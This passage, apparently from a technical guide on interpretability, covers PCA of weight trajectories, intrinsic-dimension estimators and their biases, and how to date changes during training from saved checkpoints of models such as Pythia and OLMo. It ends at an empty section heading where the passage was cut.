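The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, although the walk has no preferred direction. At time *t* of a walk with *n* steps, the position along component *k* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). The path therefore moves from one end of the first component to the other while going out and back along the second. Plotting these two components against each other gives a parabola that turns halfway through the walk.

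This happens because random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between two points on the path depends only on the number of steps between them. All long random walks therefore have nearly the same shape, and PCA produces nearly the same curve for each. Someone who didn't know this could easily mistake the turn for a phase change in training.

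Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They recorded its weights during 150,000 steps of training and compressed them with a random projection to 30,000 dimensions. The PCA curves looked much like those of a random walk, except that the first component explained more of the variance, especially near the end of training. This extra variance is evidence of a consistent drift in one direction, but a random walk also produces smooth curves.

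To build a random-walk baseline, the researcher simulates many walks with as many points and dimensions as the real path, runs the same PCA on each, and looks for features of the real path that are rare in the simulated ones. The step sizes should match too, because weights usually move less as training goes on. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also trained a linear model and found that its path looked very similar to a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate.

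The same caution applies to PCA of hidden states if the rows are one input's hidden state at successive checkpoints. It doesn't apply if the rows are the hidden states of many unrelated inputs at one checkpoint, because those rows have no order.

In *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Hu and co-authors tried two ways of mapping a training run. They trained a one-layer transformer for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) to add two numbers modulo 113. Models trained on this task first memorize the training examples and only much later start to solve new ones, a pattern known as grokking.

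At each checkpoint, they recorded the model's loss on each example in a fixed held-out set. They then ran PCA on these loss vectors, and the path on the resulting map changed direction just as the held-out loss fell sharply. Some agreement is expected because the map and the loss curve come from the same kind of data. They did not report a random-walk baseline. Still, a bend that coincides with a known event is better evidence than a bend alone. In a less familiar task, the map could help identify groups of examples that the model learned at different times.

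For their other method, Hu and co-authors summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as norms, means and variances, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the series. In such a model, each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of switching to the others. The fitted model divided the run into three phases that roughly matched memorization, generalization and convergence. This agreement is more informative because the model was fitted without the losses. But they already knew what phases to expect, and had chosen the task for that reason.

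### Choices in a manual analysis

Most numerical software can run PCA with a single command, but the person writing the script has to make several decisions that can change the result:

- Which text to use, and how much of it. Li and colleagues say their measurements need about 10,000 samples.
- Which tokens to include, and whether the software adds a start marker. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama 3.1 8B without its marker, dropping the first token no longer helped much, and the first component still explained 91% of the variance.
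- Which layer to read, and whether to do so before or after normalization, a rescaling step inside the model. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share falls from 64% to 6% across the final normalization.
- Whether to centre the data, rescale the hidden states or remove unusually long ones.
- How to summarize the variances: participation ratio, effective rank, or the number of components that reach some threshold.
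- With several checkpoints, whether to compute new components for each one or project all of them onto one set. New components can change order or flip sign between checkpoints, so the second component at one step may not correspond to the second at the next. A fixed set avoids this but can miss directions that only become important later.

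## Estimating intrinsic dimension, and what the estimates track

Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension (ID) of 1, but PCA can give a higher estimate. If the coil has ten turns, a radius of 1 and a height of about 2.4, the points vary almost equally in all three directions, so their participation ratio is about 3.

PCA gives the larger number because it uses all the points at once. A short enough piece of the wire is almost straight, so a single component would explain nearly all of its variance. Most ID estimators therefore use only the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours.

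### From neighbour distances to a dimension

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it needs the distance *r*₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance *r*₂ to the second nearest.

The method relies on how fast volume grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood doubles the length of line inside it, quadruples the area of a surface, and multiplies a *d*-dimensional volume by 2^*d*. In high dimensions, most of the volume is therefore near the edge of the neighbourhood, and a point's second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than its nearest.

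To turn this into a formula, assume that the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius *r*₂. The chance that it lies within a distance of *r*₂/*μ* is the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is *μ*^(−*d*). This gives

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}$$

The density has cancelled out, so it doesn't matter whether the points are crowded or sparse. It also follows that the logarithm of the ratio has an average of 1/*d*. Setting the observed average equal to 1/*d* gives the estimate for *N* points:

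$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}$$

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.08 and 1.15. The logarithms add up to 0.543, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.543, or about 9.2. With so few points the uncertainty is large, roughly 9.2/√5, or 4 dimensions. With 10,000 points it would be about 1% of the estimate, if the ratios were independent.

A single unusual point can also have a large effect. If the last ratio were 3 instead of 1.15, the estimate would drop from 9.2 to 3.3. Facco and colleagues deal with this by fitting a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, which gives the same result in large samples, and leaving the largest 10% of ratios out of the fit. They tried this on three artificial datasets of 2,500 points:

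| Data | True ID | Estimate from all points | Estimate without the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled hypercube | 14 | 14.09 | 13.91 |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Cauchy data, with some points very far out | 20 | 6.05 | 22.16 |

The Swiss roll is a two-dimensional sheet curled up in three-dimensional space, and TwoNN correctly estimates its dimension as two. Dropping the largest ratios barely changes the first two results and removes most of the error in the third.

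If two inputs produce identical hidden states, *r*₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined, so an analysis script has to remove duplicates first.

### Scale, noise and bias

An ID estimate depends on how far apart neighbouring points are. Facco and colleagues showed this with 50,000 points on a plane, with a tiny amount of noise added in 20 other directions. TwoNN estimated an ID of 2 from random subsets of about 1,000 points. With more points, neighbours were closer together, so the noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose.

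Strictly speaking, the noisy plane has 22 dimensions, but 2 is usually the more useful answer. Facco and colleagues discuss a similar case in a simulated molecule, whose atoms can in principle move in every direction but are mostly held in place by their neighbours. They call the dimension that an estimator would reach with infinitely many samples "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes", and want to count only the directions in which the data vary appreciably. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant.

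Other estimators use neighbours that are farther away. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) uses the distances *T*₁ to *T*ₖ from a point *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours:

$$\hat{d}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

TwoNN is the version with *k* = 2. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) generalized it in another way in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Their estimator, Gride, can use the ratio of the distances to the fourth and second neighbours, or to the 64th and 32nd. Noise affects the smallest distances most, so Gride is more robust than TwoNN. Computing the estimate from successively farther neighbours also shows how it changes with scale, without discarding data. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that Gride runs twice as fast as TwoNN.

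All three estimators underestimate the dimension when it is high. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) drew 5,000 points at a time from balls of known dimension. TwoNN and the MLE both gave values that were too low, and the error grew sharply as the dimension increased.

The cause is that even nearest neighbours are far apart in high dimensions. With 5,000 points in a two-dimensional ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically about 0.01 away. In a 50-dimensional ball it is about 0.84 away, almost at the edge. At such distances, the assumption that density is constant out to the second neighbour fails for most points.

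Differences in vector length can have an even larger effect. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) studied this in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* using DANCo, an estimator that compares the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated data of known dimension. They generated 70-dimensional data in a 100-dimensional space and gave the points different amplitudes. DANCo's estimate was 22.8, and it rose to 71.9 after they divided out the amplitudes.

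Hidden states also differ in length, especially where there are massive activations. Huang and colleagues also compared two versions of their calibrated estimator on four pretrained image networks. The versions differ only in how they treat the average angle between neighbours, but at the layer where the estimates peaked, their results differed by 100 to 214 dimensions. A single ID value for a layer therefore means little without the estimator, the number of points and the preprocessing. Most studies of neural networks instead rely on how the estimate changes.

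### Evidence that the estimates are useful

In an influential early study, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN to image classifiers. The ID was far smaller than the number of units in each layer. It rose over the early layers and fell towards the output. A lower ID in the last hidden layer predicted higher accuracy on test images.

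Ansuini and colleagues did not find this pattern in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels. This is good evidence that the pattern reflects something the networks learned about images, not just their architecture. PCA did not reveal the pattern in the trained networks, which suggested that the hidden states formed curved shapes.

In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) tracked estimated intrinsic dimension during training, computing a separate estimate for each token. In a typical experiment, they sampled 60,000 token vectors from a language model's last layer, found each vector's 128 nearest neighbours, applied TwoNN to each neighbourhood, and averaged the results.

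In one experiment, fine-tuning RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on a dataset of dialogues lowered the mean local dimension for unseen dialogues from the same dataset by 1.19 standard deviations. The mean changed by 0.08 standard deviations for Reddit comments and 0.10 for Wikipedia. The estimate thus depended on what the model had been learning, not simply on the change in its weights.

They also studied grokking, the delayed shift from memorizing to generalizing. They trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of all possible sums as training data. Accuracy on the training sums quickly became almost perfect in every case, so it could not be used to predict which models would generalize.

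The mean local dimension, computed only on the training sums, did distinguish the runs that generalized from those that didn't. It rose over the first few thousand steps in all the runs. It then fell substantially in the runs that went on to solve new sums, but stayed mostly flat in those trained on 10% or 15% of the data, which never generalized. Ruppik and colleagues describe this as predicting grokking, but they also report that the drop coincided with the rise in validation accuracy. It is more accurate to say that the estimate detects generalization as it happens, without needing held-out answers.

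The results on overfitting are harder to interpret. Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model to sort dialogue utterances into seven emotion classes. The mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then climbed back to about 8 over the rest of training. The validation loss also rose strongly after the first epoch, a standard sign of overfitting. But an accuracy measure that weights rare and common emotions equally kept improving until about the third epoch. Stopping when either the loss or the dimension began to rise would have been too early for someone who cared about rare emotions.

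In a third task, tracking what a user wants over the course of a conversation, the dimension followed accuracy more closely than the validation loss did. The loss was lowest after 7,500 batches, but accuracy kept improving long after that. The dimension kept falling too, and both levelled off at around 25,000 batches.

These changes are small compared with the effect noise can have. When Ruppik and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.01 to RoBERTa's hidden states, the estimates moved by more than one dimension, compared with a rise of about 0.75 in the emotion experiment. That rise is unlikely to be a sampling accident, because it appeared in the average over four training runs and in the training, validation and test data. But we can infer little from its size about how much the model's representation has changed. Ruppik and colleagues put more weight on changes than on absolute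 values, and advise against comparing values between architectures.

The method is also slower than PCA. TwoNN took about 20 minutes on a dual-core processor for a typical dataset of tens of thousands of points. In the grokking experiments, where measurements were frequent, each run needed 48 CPU core-hours. The estimates can be computed on other hardware during training, so they don't have to slow it down.

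### IdEst and vision models

Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) used a different kind of estimator in *IDEST*. Their score, IdEst, is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that connects all the points without forming a loop. For *n* points in *d* dimensions, the tree's total length grows in proportion to

$$n^{(d-1)/d}$$

Adding points between existing ones on a line doesn't make the tree longer, but doubling the number of points on a surface multiplies the tree's length by about √2. To estimate the dimension *d*, the researcher computes the tree for random subsets of different sizes, plots the logarithm of its length against the logarithm of *n*, measures the slope *m*, and calculates *d* = 1/(1 − *m*). Estimating a high dimension requires a precise slope, because a slope of 0.95 gives 20 dimensions and 0.96 gives 25.

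Mordacq and colleagues preferred the spanning-tree method because TwoNN can fail on very simple data. They placed up to 200 evenly spaced points on a helix, and the spanning tree gave an ID close to the correct value of 1. But for each point away from the ends, the two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so *r*₂/*r*₁ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the TwoNN estimate goes to infinity. Real data are rarely so regular, but the example shows that TwoNN depends on how evenly the points are spaced as well as on the shape they form.

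They compared IdEst with linear probes on 33 pretrained vision models, trained with 14 methods that don't use class labels. Each probe learned to classify images from the model's final representation. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between IdEst and probe accuracy was −0.74, where −1 would mean the model with the lower ID always had the higher accuracy. The correlation was also strong when they computed IdEst on ImageNet and measured accuracy on other datasets. Models trained on images with captions fit the pattern least well.

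For comparison, RankMe, a form of effective rank, had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair because RankMe's maximum depends on the number of dimensions in a model's vectors, which differs across the 33 models.

A fairer test is to choose between versions of the same model trained with different settings. Mordacq and colleagues trained several versions of each of four models and, for each model, picked the version with the lowest IdEst. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the versions selected using IdEst and RankMe from all the settings tried.

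| Model | Lowest and highest accuracy available | IdEst's choice | RankMe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| DINO, ViT-S | 48.4–69.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9–68.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-B | 49.0–66.5% | 66.4% | 61.9% |

Selecting versions by IdEst never led to a bad one, and in three of the four cases it did better than selecting by RankMe. It was also much faster than using a probe. It took 2.1 minutes instead of 64.5 for the ResNet-50, and 12.8 minutes instead of 322.7 for the largest model timed, which has a billion weights.

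Choosing the network with the lowest ID can only work among networks whose representations haven't collapsed, though. For example, a network that placed every image along one straight line would have an ID of 1 and would be useless for most classification tasks.

Mordacq and colleagues also followed three models during training. IdEst fell as probe accuracy rose, except in roughly the first ten epochs, when it was less informative. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because many quantities change steadily over a training run and any two of them will be correlated.

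The theoretical argument for IdEst is a bound in which classifier error shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* is the true dimension of the representation. With a million examples, this factor is 0.25 for *d* = 10 and 0.50 for *d* = 20, so a lower dimension should make learning easier. If the estimates don't track the true dimension, the bound no longer explains the correlations, though they still hold.

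### Why a rising estimate cannot be a rising dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that common estimators do not track the true dimension. Their proof relies on Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some fixed *L*, it never increases the distance between any two points by more than a factor of *L*.

They define the dimension at a point *x* by how fast the probability of landing near *x* shrinks with the radius:

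$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln \mu(B(x, r))}{\ln r}$$

Here *μ*(*B*(*x*, *r*)) is the share of the data within distance *r* of *x*. If that share shrinks in proportion to *r*² as *r* decreases, the dimension is 2.

A Lipschitz layer *f* with constant *L* maps every point within *r* of *x* to within *Lr* of *f*(*x*), so the ball of radius *Lr* around *f*(*x*) contains at least as much of the data as the original ball. As *r* approaches zero, the share of data near *f*(*x*) therefore shrinks no faster than *r*^*d*, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the dimension. The dimension after the layer is thus at most *d*, so a layer can't turn a line into a surface, for example.

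Most components of neural networks are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions and normalization. Standard self-attention, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. The true ID should therefore not rise from one layer to the next.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension can rise from one layer to the next even where the true dimension cannot. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, kept the last token's hidden state at each layer, and applied Gride at six scales. At the smallest scale, Gride is equivalent to TwoNN. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. They also rose in image classifiers, even for images of a single class. These rises imply that the estimates can be wrong about where the dimension is higher or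 lower, which the usual defence says they show correctly despite being biased. Schulte and Rügamer cite the TRACE preprint among the studies that found such patterns.

The estimates rise because, in the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, the estimate from this one ratio is 1/ln(1.1), or about 10.5. If both distances grow by 1, to 2 and 2.1, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the estimate nearly doubles, to about 20.5. If both distances had doubled instead, to 2 and 2.2, the estimate would not have changed.

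Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of this spreading. They found that the hidden states grew longer from layer to layer, in a pattern close to that of the neighbour distances. They ruled out the number of coordinates, which was 4,096 at every layer of all three models, and the angles between hidden states, which on average hardly changed over most of the layers.

They also computed the spectral entropy of the hidden states. In both language and vision models, it varied across layers much as the ID estimates did. They suggest that the ID estimates reflect how variance is spread over linear directions, and recommend reporting spectral entropy alongside the ID estimates.

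### What survives the objection

The theorem concerns the limit in which the radius goes to zero, but estimators use neighbours at a finite distance. The difference is extreme for language models. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts form a list of separate items, and each prompt produces an isolated point. Schulte and Rügamer show that the true ID of such a set is exactly zero at every layer, which is not what researchers want to learn when they estimate the ID of a language model's hidden states.

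It is more useful to ask how many directions matter at the scale of the neighbour distances, and that number can rise through a Lipschitz layer. In the noisy plane example, a linear layer that stretched the 20 noise directions by a factor of 10,000 would be Lipschitz, with *L* = 10,000. The noise would then be as large as the variation in the plane, and the estimate would rise from 2 towards 22, although the true dimension was 22 throughout. This is an inference from the definitions, and Schulte and Rügamer did not run the experiment. It means that a rising estimate can reflect a real change in geometry, but it does not show that the rise in language models has this cause.

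Entropy cannot fully replace the estimates either. When Mordacq and colleagues followed a DINO model during training, IdEst fell while RankMe, which is based on the same kind of entropy, rose. The hidden states spread over more linear directions while their estimated ID decreased, which could happen if they formed a thin but increasingly curved shape. Ansuini and colleagues' failure to find their pattern with PCA also suggests that linear measures cannot fully replace ID estimates. Schulte and Rügamer observed the close match across layers of finished models, using estimators based on neighbour distances, and it may not hold for other estimators or during training.

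The theorem also doesn't apply to changes in ID during training, because it compares the input and output of a layer whose weights are fixed. The hidden states at steps 5,000 and 10,000 are the outputs of two different functions applied to the same text or images, so the later states are not computed from the earlier ones. For images, the true ID at a given layer could therefore rise between those steps, as long as it never exceeded the ID of the images.

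This suggests that a changing estimate can be a useful training signal even if it does not measure dimension. In the grokking experiment, the estimate separated the runs that generalized from those that did not, and that result does not depend on what TwoNN measures. The theorem does not cover training, but that is not evidence that the estimates track the true dimension there. The estimators are the same, and if training moved a point's two nearest neighbours from distances of 1 and 1.1 to 2 and 2.1, the estimate would nearly double, just as it does between layers, even though a language model's true ID would be zero at both training steps.

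Anyone who uses such a curve can check some of the simpler explanations for a change in it. If every estimate uses the same inputs and the same number of points, the change can't come from sampling density. Recording average neighbour distances and vector lengths shows whether the hidden states are spreading out, and repeating the estimate after scaling every vector to the same length shows whether the change depends on length. Using Gride at several scales helps reveal noise. To test whether a drop means better generalization, researchers also need to measure held-out performance on the same runs.

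## Dating a change from saved checkpoints

A researcher can find out when a model acquired a property by repeating one measurement on checkpoints from the same training run. The measurement can be a probe score, a PCA summary or a dimension estimate, as long as the inputs and the layer stay the same. Using probes usually means training a new one for each checkpoint. Plotting the results against the training step gives a timeline. In its course notes, Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, suggests using 8 to 15 checkpoints for a student project.

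### Release schedules

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 154 checkpoints for each model, all on the same schedule: one at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the model trains on about 2.1 billion tokens between consecutive checkpoints in the 1,000-step part of the schedule.

Newer open models train for longer. The first stage of OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lasted 928,646 steps and covered 3.9 trillion tokens. The code repository for Ai2's *OLMo* lists checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps", but the released checkpoints are less regular. In *Stage clarifications*, a Hugging Face discussion, Neelectric pointed out extra checkpoints at steps such as 150, 600 and 2,150, and gaps at 100,000, 174,000 and five other steps. Ai2 replied that it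 had no strict rule about intervals, so it helps to list the available steps before planning a study.

Early checkpoints are often spaced logarithmically, with each step number about twice the one before, because models change fastest at the start. In Pythia-6.9B, the singular/plural probe described earlier had already reached 0.93 by step 512, so a series that began at step 1,000 would have missed almost all of that rise. Doubling also covers a long run with few checkpoints, since 18 are enough to go from step 1 to step 131,072. If 18 checkpoints were spread evenly over Pythia's 143,000 steps, the first would come at about step 8,000.

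The drawback of a doubling schedule is that the later gaps become very wide. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses 20 Pythia checkpoints on a roughly doubling schedule, and the gap between steps 64,000 and 128,000 takes up 45% of the run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) narrows the gaps late in the run for Olmo 3 7B, whose first stage had 1,413,814 steps. Its checkpoints double up to step 1,024,000, continue every 100,000 steps, and are spaced more closely just before the end.

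Large changes can also come late, when developers change the training data. *How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of how-to instructions, gives OLMo 2 7B a score of 10.43 at the end of the first stage and 22.29 after the second. In the second stage, Ai2 trained three copies on 50 billion tokens each, about 1% as many as in the first stage, and averaged their weights. Researchers would need checkpoints from within the second stage to date the improvement more closely. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* says that checkpoints are available for all three stages of that model's base training. For the reinforcement-learning stage of a smaller model, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* provides a checkpoint every 20 steps.

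### What the spacing can resolve

Suppose a probe scores at chance at step 5,000 and almost perfectly at step 6,000 and every later checkpoint. The change happened somewhere in those 1,000 steps, but we can't date it more precisely from these checkpoints. An estimate of step 5,500 would be off by at most 500 steps. If the nearest checkpoints were at steps 4,000 and 8,000, the midpoint could be off by as much as 2,000 steps.

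The spacing between checkpoints also limits what a researcher can say about order. If one property appears at step 5,200 and another at 5,700, both first show up in the step-6,000 checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which skills emerge, using checkpoints roughly every 20 billion tokens. That is about 9,500 steps in Pythia, and skills that emerge between the same two checkpoints look simultaneous.

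The date of a gradual change also depends on the chosen threshold. If accuracy rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.0 over 10,000 steps, it passes 0.9 4,000 steps after it passes 0.7. More frequent checkpoints would trace the rise more accurately, but the researcher would still have to decide which point on it counts as emergence.

A temporary change can fall between two checkpoints and leave no sign in either. If the change lasts *D* steps, the checkpoints are *I* steps apart, and its timing is random relative to them, the chance that at least one checkpoint catches it is

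$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{I}\right)$$

If a change lasts 300 steps, the probability that a checkpoint falls within it is 0.3 with checkpoints every 1,000 steps and 0.6 with checkpoints every 500. An interval of 300 steps or less guarantees at least one checkpoint during the change. But a single odd reading is easy to dismiss as noise, and guaranteeing two requires an interval of 150 steps or less. On a doubling schedule, the same change would have less than a 2% chance of containing a checkpoint if it fell between steps 16,000 and 32,000.

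More runs can help if the timing of the change varies independently from run to run. With ten runs and checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the chance that at least one run shows the change is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the change came at the same step every time, either all ten runs would show it or none would.

### Abilities that appear and fade

The best-known example of a temporary ability is in-context learning, which means using examples in the input to do a task without changing the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed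 either by copying a label from the sequence or by memorizing the labels. To find out which it was doing, the researchers tested the model on sequences with randomly assigned labels, where only copying works.

Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with identical settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so it could not have detected the decline even with more checkpoints. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

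A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, which later work has tried to explain. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning persists if the examples in the context match the one the model has to label. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a mathematical account in which a model learns a simplified version of the memorized solution before it memorizes its training tasks. The simplified version happens to be close to the general solution, so the model generalizes for a while.

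These tasks were artificial, but similar things happen in models trained on ordinary text. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints of MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models that differ in their random seeds. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to tell nouns from adjectives. They then tested it on sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of *dog* and *happy*, so the probe could rely only on sentence structure. Accuracy at layer 7 spiked early in training but was back at chance by the end, so probing only the final models would have missed the spike.

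The hidden states may still contain the structural information despite the drop. Anand and colleagues trained their probes on real words, so as the model learned which words are nouns, a probe could have come to rely on word identity, which random vectors don't provide. Training a probe on sentences with random vectors would test this.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, tracked one grammatical rule in a model with 11.5 million weights. The model should prefer *she* to *he* after "Sue cried because". On web text, it did so for 94% of held-out test items by step 925, but for almost none by step 3,500. It still preferred *he* after "Tom cried because", and the loss curve showed no sign of the change. The general preference for *he*, which is more common in the training text, had overridden the rule.

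The rule lasted for nearly 2,000 steps, so checkpoints every 1,000 steps would have caught it. Saving the model every 100 steps also let the researchers check how closely the change in behaviour coincided with a change in the model's probabilities. They tracked the average difference between the log-probabilities of *she* and *he*. In the two runs where this measure passed their validity check, it crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy began to collapse at steps 2,800 and 3,000.

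Li and Sreedhar then ran the same test on public checkpoints. The rule emerged early in every Pythia model from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, but later collapsed only in the models smaller than 410 million. So the collapse is not limited to their own training setup.

### Retraining to fill a gap

When the released checkpoints are too far apart, a researcher may be able to retrain part of the run and save more often. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, had to do this with MultiBERTs because the first official checkpoint after step 0 was at step 20,000 of 2 million. By then, the model already held close to its final amount of information for many of the tasks they wanted to probe.

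They therefore restarted training from the five official step-0 models and saved 29 additional checkpoints from each run up to step 20,000. With the official checkpoints, this gave them 290 models. They trained a probe on each model for each of nine tasks, 2,610 in all.

Most of the learning occurred in the part they had retrained. Probe scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training. Parts of speech and topics reached 90% of their final scores in that period. Grammatical dependencies converged at around step 100,000, and recognition of names kept improving after that. The researchers later fine-tuned some of the checkpoints on the same tasks, and for most tasks the largest gains also came between steps 1,000 and 20,000, which supports the probe results without relying on probes.

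The date also depends on the choice of measure. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues recorded each probe's codelength, the number of bits needed to describe the probe and transmit the labels with its help. Codelength falls as a property becomes easier to read from the hidden states. For parts of speech, the probe's score levelled off around step 10,000, but the codelength kept falling. Someone looking only at scores would conclude that learning had finished while the model was still reorganizing the information.

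They couldn't replay the original training exactly because its text wasn't public, so they put together a similar collection. To check the result, they continued training to step 40,000 and compared the checkpoints that overlapped with the original ones. The probe scores followed the same path. They also measured the angle between the subspaces that the probes read from, which is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for unrelated ones. This angle was around 60° between the new and original runs, and over 80° between runs with different seeds. The new checkpoints are therefore good evidence of when scores rose, but weaker evidence of the directions in which the original models stored the information.

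An exact replay has to reproduce everything that affects an update:

- The weights and the optimizer state. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, and a checkpoint that contains only the weights doesn't include them.
- The same batches of text in the same order. Biderman and colleagues supply a tool that rebuilds Pythia's batches, and *OLMo* (2024) describes similar tools for the first OLMo models.
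- The learning rate at that point in the schedule, and the state of the random number generator if training uses randomness, for instance to switch off units at random.
- The same software, numerical precision and arrangement of processors. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and later updates can magnify the difference.

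Even a model's original developers may not be able to reproduce its training run exactly. Ai2 went back to step 0 of OLMo 2 1B and retrained the first 37,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Starting at step 0 avoids the need to restore Adam's averages, which are still zero at that point. But the page for *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* says the new checkpoints are not identical to those from the original run, because training is not deterministic. Both releases include checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which researchers can compare to check how far the two runs diverged.

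Retraining a short stretch between checkpoints takes much less compute than repeating a whole run. A 1,000-step gap between Pythia checkpoints is 0.7% of its training, and saving every 50 steps while retraining it would date a lasting change to within 50 steps. If the retraining doesn't exactly reproduce the original run, though, the change may have happened somewhat earlier or later in the original.

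A researcher can also test a cause by changing something and retraining from a saved checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of Pythia's training with most masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on the benchmark they targeted.

### How much timelines vary between runs

A change dated precisely in one run may happen at a different time in other runs of the same model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five small Pythia models nine more times each, varying the initial weights and which examples went into each batch. The new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints and, together with the original runs, gave ten seeds per model size.

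They then sorted each run's checkpoints into five states with the hidden Markov method that Hu and co-authors used to study grokking. The table gives the average step at which runs moved from each state to the next, with the spread between seeds. It leaves out two 410M runs whose loss spiked.

| Model size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
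| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

For the four smaller sizes, the spread is at most 3,500 steps, so a single run is a reasonable guide. The spread for the 160M model is zero because the change showed up at the same checkpoint in all ten runs. The checkpoints there are 1,000 steps apart, so the runs may have changed at different steps.

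For the 410M model, by contrast, the timing of the first change has a spread larger than its average, which is only possible if a minority of the runs changed much later than the rest. Van der Wal and colleagues leave the reason for future work. With that much variation, saving one 410M run every 100 steps would do little to predict when the next run will change, and the storage would be better used for more seeds.

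These transitions are changes in the statistics of the weights, and the number of states was fixed in advance, so they need not correspond to new abilities. The same study ran probes for seven tasks. Across model sizes and seeds, the scores began to improve at around step 1,000, and for most tasks they were stable by around step 10,000, except in the smallest models. These dates are rough, but they are more consistent than you would expect from the 410M row.

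### Storage, and questions that come later

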